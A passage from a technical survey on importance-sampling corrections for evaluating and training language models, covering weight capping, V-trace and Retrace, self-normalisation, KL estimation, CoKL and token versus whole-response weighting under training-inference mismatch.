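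They tested the method on the Bing search engine, where a threshold called a reserve determines which advertisements appear in the most prominent position. For five weeks they multiplied the reserves by random factors, mostly between 0.52 and 1.74, and recorded 22 million result pages. They then reweighted these pages to predict clicks, revenue and the number of advertisements at other reserve levels. The inner intervals widened sharply outside the tested range of factors. Within that range, the predictions closely matched the results of a separate test in which they lowered the reserves by about 18%.

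This is good evidence for the method when the weights come from a single number whose distribution the experimenter controls, but weaker evidence for language models, whose weights are products over hundreds of tokens. Bottou and colleagues also set their limit at the fifth-largest weight in the data. In the two-outcome example, that limit would remove the harmful reply from any batch containing only one.

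### The model that capped weights describe

Capping can also be seen as a change to the model under evaluation. Multiplying the capped weight by the sampling probability gives min(w, c)·μ(y) = min(c·μ(y), π(y)). In other words, the current model keeps its own probability for a response unless that exceeds c times the sampling model's, in which case it gets c times the sampling model's. These numbers add up to the mean capped weight. Dividing by it produces a proper probability distribution:

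π_c(y) = min(c·μ(y), π(y)) / Σ min(c·μ, π).

The capped average is therefore the average of f under π_c, multiplied by the mean capped weight.

The same distribution appears in V-trace, a training method that Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *IMPALA*. IMPALA is a reinforcement-learning system from DeepMind in which many copies of a model play games while a central learner updates the parameters. The copies' parameters lag behind the learner's, so their experience is off-policy. V-trace uses this experience to estimate the current model's value function V(x), the expected total future reward from a situation x, discounted by a factor γ per step. For a language model, x would be the prompt and the text so far.

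V-trace moves V(x_s) towards the target

V(x_s) + Σ γ^(t−s) · (c_s · … · c_(t−1)) · ρ_t · [r_t + γV(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t)],

where r_t is the reward at step t. The bracket is the temporal difference: how much better the step turned out than V predicted. Both c_t and ρ_t are the weight of the action at step t, but with separate caps.

The cap on ρ determines what V-trace converges to. For a single decision with reward r, learning stops when the average of ρ·(r − V) under μ is zero. If the cap is c, solving for V gives Σ min(cμ, π)·r / Σ min(cμ, π), which is the average reward under π_c. Espeholt and colleagues prove more generally that, when V can store a separate value for every situation, V-trace converges to the value function of a policy between π and μ. That policy is π when the cap is infinite and μ when the cap is close to zero. The cap on the other weights changes only how quickly V-trace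 converges.

In the two-outcome example, a cap of 10 produces a policy with a harm rate of 0.0001/0.9991, or about 0.0001. V-trace would correctly estimate the value of this policy, which is ten times safer than the current model. With a cap of 1, the harm rate would be almost exactly the sampling model's 0.00001, so the estimate would not reflect the hundredfold increase from the sampling model to the current one.

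Because of the division, V-trace doesn't have the one-sided bias of a plain capped average. If the reward is 1 for a harmless reply, V-trace with a cap of 10 converges to about 0.9999, above the true 0.999. The policy updates use the same capped weights. Espeholt and colleagues note that these updates follow the gradient for the in-between policy. Their method relies on the difference being small when the cap is large enough.

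### Retrace and the correct answer

Truncating weights does not always change the answer. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, introduced Retrace, an earlier method that caps each weight at 1 and still converges to the value of the current policy. It learns an action-value function Q(x, a), the expected future reward after taking action a in situation x. Its temporal difference is

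r_t + γ · (average of Q(x_(t+1), ·) under π) − Q(x_t, a_t).

The middle term averages over all possible next actions using the current policy's known probabilities, so it needs no importance weight. When Q is correct, the temporal difference is zero on average after any action, so its average stays at zero when it is multiplied by a capped weight. V-trace has only one value per situation, rather than one per action, so it has to weight the sampled action to correct for how often the sampling policy chose it, and capping that weight causes the bias.

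In Retrace, the capped weights are multiplied together to form the trace, which determines how much the temporal-difference error at a later step affects the values of earlier ones. Munos and colleagues prove that any trace weights between 0 and the true weight lead to the same correct limit, whatever the two policies are. Each update multiplies the largest error in Q by γ or less. This multiplier is close to γ when the traces are close to zero and can be much smaller when they stay close to 1, so truncating the weights slows convergence.

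Capping the weights can slow learning substantially. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) reports that Retrace sometimes cuts its traces so early that learning from several uncorrected steps works better, despite the bias. It proposes mixing some of the sampling policy into the policy being evaluated. This keeps the weights closer to 1 and speeds up learning, but the method converges to the value of the mixture rather than that of the original policy.

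Retrace's guarantee also assumes enough data to learn Q for every relevant action. In the two-outcome example, one harmful reply would be enough to learn that its harm score is 1, and the current model's known probability of that reply would then give the correct answer of 0.001. But the sampling model produces a harmful reply only once in 100,000 attempts on average. Until one appears, the estimate of Q for the harmful reply depends on its initial value or on generalisation from other replies.

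### Masking, corrections and smoother limits

Masking removes the whole contribution of every response with a weight above c, a total loss of Σ π(y)·f(y) over those responses. For a non-negative f, this loss is at least as large as the loss from capping at c. In the example, masking weights above 10 gives an estimate of zero in every batch.

Masking makes more sense when the large weights are errors. Li recommends it for language-model training when responses with very high weights are likely to be garbage, and recommends capping for clean data with a moderate mismatch. In a safety evaluation, a high weight may instead indicate a behaviour that the current model has newly acquired, and masking would remove the evidence of it. Li also describes capped whole-response weights as unbiased in a summary table, but by the formula above, that is true in general only if no weight exceeds the cap.

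A learned prediction can replace some of what the cap removes. *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, a 2016 paper that introduced the training method ACER, starts from an exact decomposition, which for an average of f is

average of f under π = average of min(w, c)·f under μ + average of (1 − c/w)₊·f under π.

The second term is the part that capping removes, rewritten as an average under the current model. It applies only to actions with weights above c. ACER replaces the unknown f in this term with a neural network's prediction f̂, so the remaining bias depends on the network's error for those actions. Suppose a predictor gives the harmful reply a score of 0.5 when the correct score is 1. With a cap of 10, the correction adds 0.0009 × 0.5 = 0.00045, and the expected estimate rises from 0.0001 to 0.00055.

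A doubly robust estimator uses the prediction for every response and applies weights only to its errors:

average of f̂ under π + average of w·(f − f̂) under μ.

The doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are exact, hence the name. Munos and colleagues make the related point that with exact weights, a baseline such as Q only reduces the variance. If the evaluator caps the weights, the capping formula gives the bias, with f − f̂ in place of f. ACER's decomposition has the same bias with the same predictor, but the doubly robust estimator has lower variance when the predictions are good, because its random part contains only the prediction errors.

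Both methods need an average of predictions under the current model. For a single token, a program can compute this average by summing over the vocabulary. For whole responses, an evaluator has to sample from the current model, and could then grade those samples directly. In that case, the correction is useful mainly when grading takes far more resources than sampling.

Other estimators reduce large weights gradually:

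- **Implicit exploration** replaces π/μ with π/(μ + δ) for a small constant δ. For a non-negative f, the estimate can only be too low. The reduction depends on μ alone, so it also affects responses that are rare under both models and have a weight of 1. Almost every long response has a tiny probability. A hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each give about 10⁻³⁰, so any ordinary δ would reduce all whole-response weights to practically nothing. The method is better suited to single tokens.
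- **Logarithmic smoothing** replaces w·f with log(1 + λ·w·f)/λ for a non-negative f. This is close to w·f when w·f is small and grows only logarithmically when it is large. The estimate can again only be too low, by at most λ/2 times the average of (w·f)² under μ. Unlike with a hard cap, a larger weight always counts for more.
- **Soft truncation**, which Ionides suggests, moves each weight smoothly towards the cap as it approaches it. Weights just below the cap go up slightly, so the direction of the bias is no longer certain even for a harm rate.

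The next table applies most of these methods to the two-outcome example with 10,000 replies and a true harm rate of 0.001. The limit is 10 for every method that uses one, and the predictor scores the harmful reply 0.5 and the harmless one 0. Implicit exploration uses δ = 0.00009, which also reduces the harmful reply's weight to 10, and logarithmic smoothing uses λ = 0.01.

| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error | What it needs besides the weights |
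|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 0.001 | 0.0032 | nothing |
| Capping | 0.0001 | 0.00032 | a cap |
| Masking | 0 | 0 | a limit |
| ACER's correction | 0.00055 | 0.00032 | a cap, a predictor and its average under π |
| Doubly robust, uncapped | 0.001 | 0.0016 | a predictor and its average under π |
| Doubly robust, capped | 0.00055 | 0.00016 | a cap, a predictor and its average under π |
| Implicit exploration | 0.0001 | 0.00032 | δ and the probabilities under μ |
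| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.00069 | 0.0022 | λ |

Without a predictor, less bias comes with a larger standard error. The methods with a predictor do better on both, but only to the extent that the predictor detects a harm that may not have been in its training data. In the 90% of batches with no harmful reply, their nonzero estimates come entirely from the predictor, while the other methods all give zero. None of these estimates alone gives a safe upper limit on harm.

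### How gradient bias depends on the clip width

Training averages gradients, which have no fixed sign. Wu and Xu (2026) bound the bias for this case in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*. They clip each token's weight to the range from 1 − c to 1 + c, so c here is the width on either side of 1, not an upper limit. Setting c to zero makes every weight 1, which removes the correction. Unlike the PPO clip, this rule keeps the token's gradient and changes only its multiplier.

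Let A_max be the largest possible advantage and G the largest possible length of the gradient of a token's log-probability. The length of the bias is then at most

A_max · G · average over contexts of Σ μ(y) · (|w(y) − 1| − c)₊,

where y is now the next token and a context is the prompt plus the text so far. The sum has the same form as the capping formula, except that it counts the excess on both sides. The bound falls as c grows, with each further increase in width bringing at most as much improvement as the one before. It reaches zero once the range includes every weight.

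Wu and Xu measured the bias with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 500 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. They ran the model with the same parameters in different software or number formats and compared each version with a 32-bit reference. The next table gives the bias as a share of the gradient's length.

| Version that produced the samples | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.10 | c = 0.20 |
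|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, 16-bit | 3.08% | 1.52% | 0.57% | 0.05% |
| 8-bit parameters | 11.42% | 9.75% | 8.18% | 5.47% |
| 16-bit, with extra rounding in the attention step | 28.19% | 25.68% | 23.22% | 18.62% |

A clip width of 0.20 removes nearly all the bias for the 16-bit vLLM sampler, where only 0.23% of sampled tokens have weights outside the clip range. With 8-bit parameters, 10.65% of tokens fall outside it, and about half the bias remains. In the version with extra rounding, the weights are heavy-tailed, with sampled values from about 10⁻⁹ to 125, and the same clip removes only a third of the bias.

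Wu and Xu measured the bias only on the first token of each reply, using artificial advantages that depended on a token's rank. They calculated the gradient with respect to the model's output scores, not its parameters, and did not carry out full training runs. Without clipping, their theoretical bound was 9 to 11 times the measured bias, so it is more useful for showing how the bias depends on the width than for predicting its size. The bound also applies to single tokens, and not all developers clip at that level. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among recent models trained with token-level clipping, and Ling-2.6 among those trained with response-level clipping.

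## Dividing by the sum of the weights

Capping limits each weight separately. Self-normalisation rescales all the weights in a batch by the same factor, so that they sum to 1. If θ is the true value, meaning the average of f under the current model, the self-normalised estimate of θ is

θ̂ = Σ w·f / Σ w.

The plain estimate divides the same numerator by n. Since the weights average 1 in the long run, the two estimates agree in very large batches.

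The self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of the values of f in the batch, so unlike the plain estimate, it can't fall outside their range. In the two-outcome example, a batch of 100 replies with two harmful ones gives a plain estimate of the harm rate of 2, or 200%, and a self-normalised estimate of 0.67.

Multiplying every weight by the same constant also leaves the estimate unchanged, so the estimate can be computed even when the target distribution is known only up to a constant factor. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) train a language model towards a "power distribution", formed by taking a fixed model's probability for each complete answer, raising it to a power α, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The rescaling constant is a sum over every possible answer, which has far too many terms to compute, but it cancels when the weights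 are normalised.

### When normalising reduces the variance

In large batches, the variance of the self-normalised estimate is 1/n times the average of w²(f − θ)² under the sampling model. For the plain estimate, it is 1/n times the average of w²f², minus θ²/n. Normalising therefore helps most when f hardly varies. If f is always 1, the plain estimate equals the mean weight, which varies between batches, while the self-normalised estimate is always 1.

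For a rare harm, normalising barely changes the variance, and the standard error in the example is about 0.0032 either way. But it makes the estimate of the *harmless* rate much worse. A batch with no harmful reply gives a plain harmless rate of 0.999, which is almost exactly right. Dividing by the sum of the weights discards the mean weight's shortfall from 1 and gives a harmless rate of 1. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) reports mixed results on synthetic data. Normalising reduced the mean squared error when some weights were very high, made little difference in a second setting and slightly increased the error in a third.

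An additive control variate also uses the known mean, by subtracting b·(mean weight − 1) from the plain estimate for some constant b. This adds no bias if b is fixed in advance, because the subtracted term averages zero. In large batches, the self-normalised estimate behaves like the version with b = θ, so the best choice of b does at least as well. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) argues for using this method instead of self-normalisation. In the example, b = 1 gives 1 minus the plain harmless rate, which is about 0.001 even in a batch with no harmful reply. With real models, noise in the harmless weights would usually hide such a small value.

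### The bias and how it fades

Normalising introduces a bias because the expected value of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the expected values. Subtracting θ from the estimate gives

θ̂ − θ = (mean of w·(f − θ)) / (mean of w),

where both means are over the batch. The numerator has an expected value of zero, so the bias comes only from the way it varies together with the denominator. When the mean weight is close to 1, dividing by it is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − (mean weight − 1). The bias is then approximately minus the expected product of the numerator and (mean weight − 1). Different samples are independent, so only the n products that pair a sample with itself contribute, and each carries a factor of 1/n². This leaves

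bias ≈ −(1/n) · average under μ of w²(f − θ).

The estimate is too low if the responses with large weights tend to have above-average f, and too high if they tend to have below-average f. With only two outcomes, the bias always moves the estimate towards the sampling model's rate. In the example, the average of w²(f − θ) is about 0.099, so with 10,000 responses the bias is about −0.00001, or 1% of the true harm rate.

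*Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), a paper on quantum computing, derives the formula by the same kind of expansion. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) proves it formally, under a condition slightly stronger than a finite average of w²|f − θ| and with weights that are not too often close to zero. The squared bias then shrinks like 1/n² and the variance like 1/n, so in a single large batch the bias is negligible compared with the random error.

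The guarantee is weaker when the weights have no finite second moment. For a bounded f and weights with a tail of shape k between 0.5 and 1, Deligiannidis and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks essentially like n^(k−1), the same slow rate as for the plain average.

Dividing by the sum of the weights does not make up for missing replies either. A batch with no harmful reply still gives an estimate of zero, and a batch of 10,000 with one harmful reply gives 100/10,089, or about 0.0099, instead of the 0.01 from dividing by 10,000.

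### Groups of 8 or 16 responses

Training algorithms such as GRPO generate a small group of responses to each prompt, often 8 or 16. If the program normalises the weights within each group, n is the group size, which is too small for the large-sample formula to work. For the two-outcome example with n = 8, the formula would give a bias of −0.012, twelve times the harm rate in magnitude.

With a single response, the weight cancels, since w·f/w = f, so the estimate's expected value is the average of f under the sampling model, regardless of the current model. A program that draws one response per prompt and normalises per prompt therefore makes no off-policy correction.

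In larger groups the weight cancels only partly. A normalised weight can't exceed 1, and an ordinary sample in a group of n has a normalised weight of 1/n, so no response can count more than n times as much as an ordinary one. Normalising within a group therefore acts like a cap of n on the weight. The next table shows the effect on the harmful reply, whose true weight is 100.

| Group size | Weight at which a single harmful reply counts | Expected harm rate |
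|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 0.000075 |
| 16 | 13.9 | 0.00014 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.00099 |

Averaging over more groups does not remove this bias. An evaluator who splits 10,000 replies into 1,250 groups of 8 and averages the results has an expected estimate of 0.000075, and using a million groups would not change it. Deligiannidis and colleagues describe the general problem, which arises whenever a program averages many small biased estimates. If the bias within a group of n samples shrinks like 1/n, the mean squared error for a total of C samples shrinks only like C^(−2/3), even with the best group size, compared with 1/C for unbiased groups. They also list gradient-based training among the cases where this bias can matter, although its effect ranges from a permanent error to nothing noticeable.

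As with capping, the bias can also be read as a change of model. Suppose a program draws n responses from the sampling model and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The expected self-normalised estimate equals the average of f over responses picked this way. When n = 1, the picked response follows the sampling model, and as n grows, its distribution approaches the current model's. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that the KL divergence of this distribution from the sampling model is never larger than that of the current model.

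A group's effective sample size can also be smaller than the number of candidates in it. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues use groups of 16 and state that their gradient estimate has a bias of order 1/n. With α = 4, if they had sampled at the ordinary temperature, the log-weights of two candidates would have differed by about 37 after 64 tokens, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. One candidate would then have received almost all the normalised weight, making the effective sample size about 1. The update would have trained the model on that one candidate, chosen mostly by chance. They avoided this by sampling at a temperature of 1/4, which kept the effective sample size between about 6 and 10.

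### Capping and then normalising

Practitioners often cap the weights first and normalise afterwards. The estimate is then Σ min(w, c)·f / Σ min(w, c). As the sample grows, it converges to the average of f under π_c, the distribution between π and μ that V-trace also evaluates. If m is the mean capped weight, the remaining bias is

−(1/m) · Σ μ(y) · (w(y) − c)₊ · (f(y) − θ).

This is the capping formula with f − θ in place of f, divided by m. It does not depend on the sample size n, so with a fixed cap, drawing more samples does not reduce this part of the bias. Small batches also add the ordinary self-normalisation bias. Only a cap that rises with n, as in Ionides's rule, removes both.

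Normalising restores the total weight to 1, but it spreads the weight that the cap removed over all the responses in proportion to their capped weights. In the two-outcome example, a cap of 10 removes 0.0009 of the total weight, all from the harmful reply. Normalising returns about one part in 10,000 of this to the harmful reply and gives the rest to the harmless one. The long-run estimate is still about 0.0001, a tenth of the true rate.

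Normalising helps more when the cap removes weight evenly. In the earlier case of 1,000-token responses with a mean capped weight of 0.30, a model that always behaved harmfully had an estimated harm rate of about 30%. Normalising would correct this to 100%. But suppose the true harm rate is 10% and the cap removes weight only from harmless responses. The plain capped estimate would be right, and dividing by 0.30 would raise it to 33%.

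So a capped and normalised harm rate can be too high or too low, whereas capping alone can only lower its expected value. Normalising also removes the upper limit from the previous section, which was 1 minus the capped harmless rate. The normalised harmful and harmless rates always add up to 1, so subtracting the harmless rate from 1 just gives the harm estimate again. In the example, the supposed upper limit falls from 0.001 to 0.0001.

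### Propensity overfitting

Self-normalisation became more widely used in learning from logged data because algorithms could exploit the plain estimate. In this setting, an algorithm looks for a policy that would have performed well on past data, such as a search engine's records of the results it showed and the ones people clicked. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) showed that an algorithm optimising the plain estimate can improve a policy's estimated score by changing the sum of the weights, without choosing better actions. The paper called this propensity overfitting, after the "propensities", the probabilities with which the logging policy chose its actions.

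Their example has k possible inputs and k possible outputs. The loss is −2 if the output matches the input and −1 otherwise, and lower is better, so the best policy has a true loss of −2. The logging policy picks each output with probability 1/k. Suppose every input in the log is different. A policy that repeats the logged output for each input has a weight of k on every sample, so its estimated loss is −k or lower. With 100 outputs, the estimate is −100 or lower, at least 50 times the best possible true loss, although the policy has only memorised random choices.

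Adding 2 to every loss, which makes the losses 0 and 1, doesn't help. If a policy never produces any of the logged outputs, every weight is zero and its estimated loss is 0, the same as the best policy's. The algorithm favours policies that raise the sum of the weights when losses are negative and policies that lower it when losses are positive.

The self-normalised estimate stays between the lowest and highest observed loss, and adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the estimate. With 100 outputs, the memorising policy would get an estimated loss of about −1.01, the average loss in the log. Ordinary overfitting is still possible, because a policy that agrees with the log only where the logging policy happened to be right gets the best possible estimated loss, −2, even if it chooses wrong outputs everywhere else.

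Swaminathan and Joachims compared the two estimates on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. Both of their algorithms also capped the weights and penalised the estimated variance. The normalised version made fewer labelling errors on all four datasets, averaged over ten runs. The mean weight, which should be 1, shows the difference more directly:

| | Mean weight of the chosen policy, range over four datasets | Wrong labels per item on the TMC dataset |
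|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate, positive losses | 0.00 to 0.27 | 17.3 |
| Plain estimate, negative losses | 1.2 to 5.4 | 2.15 |
| Self-normalised, positive losses | 0.84 to 0.98 | 2.08 |
| Self-normalised, negative losses | 0.82 to 0.98 | 2.07 |

The TMC dataset has 22 labels, so 17.3 errors is worse than guessing at random. This is strong evidence that normalising removes the dependence on how the losses are shifted. Normalising improved much less on the plain estimate when that estimate used well-chosen losses. It was also not enough on its own. When Swaminathan and Joachims removed the variance penalty, the errors on TMC rose from 2.07 to 3.61.

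*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) points out that earlier work gave an example of propensity overfitting but no formal definition. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024), the new policy can choose actions that the logging policy never took, so the expected weight is below 1 and normalising is no longer correct even with unlimited data. The paper notes that an optimiser can then raise its estimated reward by moving probability away from the logged actions, because this shrinks the denominator. Capping the weights also brings their expected value below 1, so normalising capped weights isn't guaranteed to be correct with unlimited data either.

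### Estimating KL divergence from the normalised weights

The normalised weights also give an estimate of how far the current model is from the sampling model. Let v be a response's normalised weight, w/Σw. The estimate is

D̂ = Σ v · log(n·v) = log n − (entropy of the normalised weights).

D̂ is zero when all the weights are equal and log n when one response has all the weight. As n grows, it converges to KL(π‖μ), the divergence that determines the Chatterjee–Diaconis sample size. This is the same as the divergence from the reference model used in the training penalty only if the reference model produced the samples.

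In October 2026, Phan and colleagues proved that for every sample size

expected value of D̂ < KL(π‖μ) + log 2.

The bound requires that the two models can produce the same responses, that the samples are independent and that the KL divergence is finite. Earlier bounds of this kind also required a limit on the weights or finite higher moments, which heavy-tailed weights may not have. The excess of log 2, or about 0.69, is probably larger than necessary, since a numerical search suggested that the true maximum may be near 0.15.

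The bound limits how much D̂ can overstate the divergence on average, but not how much it can understate it. With 8 samples D̂ can't exceed 2.08, and with 16 it can't exceed 2.77. For the 4,000-token responses considered earlier, the true divergence was 20. With 16 samples, D̂ would be less than a seventh of that, and it couldn't reach 20 without about 500 million samples. In the two-outcome example, D̂ is exactly zero whenever the batch contains no harmful reply. A low value is therefore no evidence that the current model has stayed close to the sampling model.

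D̂ is more useful when the system in use draws the small group itself. Soft Best-of-N draws N responses from a base model and returns one of them, chosen with probability proportional to exp(β·reward), where β here sets how strongly the choice favours high rewards. Users therefore receive responses from the picked-response distribution described above. Phan and colleagues prove that the expected value of D̂ is an upper limit on that distribution's divergence from the base model. In tests on small artificial distributions, averaging D̂ over 16 groups gave a reliable upper limit, and averaging over 64 groups came very close to the expected value.

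### CoKL, a clipped and self-normalised penalty

A recent training penalty combines small groups, clipped weights and normalising. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CoKL to stop a model from losing old skills while it learns new ones. An ordinary KL penalty also holds the model to the reference model's mistakes. CoKL compares only the correct responses, penalising changes in their relative probabilities while leaving the model free to answer correctly more often. Its gradient is

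−(average of ∇log π(y) over the reference model's correct responses) + (average of ∇log π(y) over the current model's correct responses).

The second average is self-normalised, because the program adds up the gradients of the correct responses in a group and divides by their number. If a group has no correct response, the program drops the term. With fresh samples from the current model, the paper derives the exact effect of this rule. Let Z be the probability that the current model answers correctly and G the group size. The expected gradient is then the true CoKL gradient minus

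(1 − Z)^G · ∇log Z.

Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so the extra term pushes the model to answer correctly more often. For groups of 8, the factor (1 − Z)^G falls from 0.43 when the model is right 10% of the time to 0.004 when it is right half the time. The paper also proves that this small-group effect does not change the best possible policy, which always answers correctly and keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers.

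In training, the samples come from a slightly older version of the model. CoKL gives each correct response its whole-response weight, clipped to the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and divides by the sum of these clipped weights. The paper states that the exact result does not hold here because of the self-normalisation, the mismatch between the two models and the clipping. It holds only at the moment of sampling, when the models are identical and every weight is 1.

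Clipped and normalised weights may correct very little. If the older model is right 10% of the time, 43% of its groups of 8 contain no correct response and 38% contain exactly one. A lone correct response gets a normalised weight of 1 whatever its importance weight, so the weights have no effect in about four groups out of five. In the other groups, clipping limits how much the weights can differ. If ε = 0.2, for example, one correct response can count at most 1.5 times as much as another.

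CoKL nevertheless performed well in the paper's experiments, which trained three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics and then on chat. On a combined score for keeping the old skill and learning the new one, it beat the best alternative by 1.4 to 2.4 points, on a scale where training on chat without a penalty scores 50. Removing the term that uses the clipped weights lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 88.3 to 85.9, so the term seems useful even when biased. The experiments can't show how much the bias lowers the score, because they don't compare the term with an unclipped or freshly sampled version.

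## Weighting tokens or whole responses during training

P3O weights each token separately, while CoKL gives every token in a response the same weight. The choice makes little difference for short responses. For long ones, token weights are stable but estimate the wrong gradient. Weighting the whole response corrects this, but the weights then vary so much that they are rarely usable without a cap.

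### What each weight corrects

Training follows the gradient of the expected reward. If R(y) is the reward for a complete response, this gradient is

g = average under π of R(y) · ∇log π(y),

where ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes the response more likely. It is the sum of one such term for each token. When the responses come from the sampling model, the importance-sampling identity gives

g = average under μ of w(y) · R(y) · ∇log π(y).

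Every token's term should therefore be multiplied by the weight of the whole response, w(y). Token weighting uses the token's own ratio instead. This corrects for the change in that token's probability between the sampling model and the current model, but not for changes in the probability of the preceding text. It also doesn't correct for the following text, even though the reward depends on that text too.

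Suppose that some harmful replies are each 50 tokens long and begin with "Sure". The current model is 100 times as likely as the sampling model to choose this word, but both models give the same probabilities to the tokens that follow. The first token then has a weight of 100, and the other 49 each have a weight of 1. Whole-response weighting applies the weight of 100 to all 50 tokens, while token weighting applies it only to the first. If the replies have a negative score, token weighting therefore discourages "Sure" at full strength but the harmful text after it at a hundredth of the correct strength.

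*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a weight between these two, the product of the token ratios through the current token. In the example, this also gives all 50 tokens a weight of 100. The paper describes the weight as unbiased and lower in variance than the whole-response weight. That is true if each token's advantage depends only on the text so far. A reward for the finished response also depends on later tokens, and this weight does not correct for them.

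Li and Liu (2025) compared token and whole-response weights in a series of posts about training runs that collapse. They assume that the expected reward is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. An update of size η along an estimated gradient ĝ then improves the expected reward, on average, by at least

η · (dot product of g and the average of ĝ) − (L·η²/2) · (average squared length of ĝ).

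Bias can make the first term small or negative, so training moves towards the wrong solution. Variance increases the second term, so only tiny steps are safe and training stalls.

In one analysis, token weights have a bias of order T²·Δ for a response of T tokens, where Δ is the largest total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the two models' next-token distributions. Whole-response weights have no bias, but their variance is of order (1 + χ²)^T, where χ² is the largest chi-squared divergence for a single token. Both results assume the worst token in the worst context at every position. They describe how fast the error can grow with length, but the error in a real run may be much smaller.

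Li and Liu consider the token bias tolerable when the two models differ only through recent updates, which the training algorithm can limit. When software differences add to the gap, they consider the bias dangerous and recommend capped whole-response weights. But a cap can remove much of the total weight when responses are long. In the earlier case of 1,000-token responses, a cap of 10 removed about 70% of it.

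### How the error grows with length

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar growth rate for the gap between the improvement that token-weighted training predicts and the improvement it actually makes. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the argument has four steps:

1. At any one position, using the current model's token probabilities instead of the sampling model's changes the expected reward by at most 2Δ.
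2. By position t, the distribution of the preceding text may have shifted by up to (t − 1)·Δ.
3. Averaging the change from step 1 over the wrong distribution of preceding texts causes an error of at most 2 · 2Δ · (t − 1)·Δ.
4. Adding up all the positions gives at most 2T(T − 1)·Δ², which is no more than T(T − 1) times the largest KL divergence for a single token.

For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of 0.0001 per token, the bound is about 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. The paper also gives tighter bounds. One of them replaces step 2 with a shift that grows like the square root of t, which gives

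(4/3) · T^1.5 · (largest KL divergence for a single token).

This bound is about 35 in the same example, which is still far too high to guarantee anything. The divergence would have to be below about 0.000003 per token to bring the bound under 1. These bounds describe the worst case, so a high value does not show that the actual error is large.

Li, Liu and colleagues propose dropping every response in which any token's divergence exceeds a limit. This rule removes long responses more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 exceeded the limit, the rule would drop about 1% of 100-token responses and 34% of 4,096-token responses. They therefore offer a variant that reduces this bias against long responses.

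### Same parameters, different software

PPO and GRPO already used token weights to correct for updates made since sampling. In 2025 the mismatch between generating and training software gave these weights a second use. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0, although both programs were running the same parameters. Their correction, truncated importance sampling (TIS), multiplies each token's gradient by

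min(probability in the training software / probability in the generating software, C).

In the extreme case above, the weight is 0, so the token drops out of the update. If a token instead has zero probability under the generator but high probability under the training software, the support condition fails and no weight can correct the mismatch.

Yao and colleagues list five open-source training libraries that have adopted TIS. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that TIS kept training stable even when the generator ran at reduced precision. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the bias from the cap small, but the cap is only one source of bias. Even if C were too high to affect any token, the preceding text would remain uncorrected.

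A single cap also treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token's weight can't exceed 1 divided by its sampling probability, so a cap of 2 never affects a token sampled with a probability above 0.5. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the mismatch acts as a shift in the token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and that the size of this shift varies much less with the token's probability than the weight does. The paper's method, calibrated importance sampling, limits this shift. For example, if the odds may at most double, the weight limit is 1.98 for a token with a sampling probability of 0.01 and 1.05 for one with a probability of 0.9.

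The paper tested this on three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks process a token, which can make the token's probability jump. The shifts in these models had a heavy upper tail. Calibrated importance sampling had the highest average over five benchmarks among the methods compared, and it was less biased on unlikely tokens than TIS. Limiting small weights as well as large ones lowered accuracy on held-out problems.

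Other developers mask whole responses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe four GRPO runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was learning to use tools over several turns. Each step used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 prompts. Some runs made one update per batch and the others made four. In every run, the gradient suddenly exploded and the model collapsed. The runs with one update per batch always sampled from the current parameters, so the software is the most likely cause of their collapse.

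Liu and colleagues recommend dropping responses with extreme whole-response weights. One version of the rule uses the geometric mean of the token weights, so its limits do not depend on response length. They say DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted this version. They have since revised their post, narrowing its claims to what the runs support and correcting several derivations.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that masking or clipping extreme samples can itself cause collapse in long runs. It argues that the mismatch grows as optimisation proceeds, rather than being a fixed numerical error, and proposes adjusting the learning rate during training instead of masking or clipping. The numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant in the runs by Li, Zhou and Lan described earlier, but those runs lasted only 40 steps, so they do not show whether it would grow in longer ones.

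Reducing the mismatch at its source avoids the need to choose a weight. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists three ways to do this: recording which sub-networks the generator used and reusing them in training, making the generation and training programs produce bit-for-bit identical results, or running both in FP16, a number format that rounds less coarsely than the usual BF16.

### GSPO's length-normalised weight

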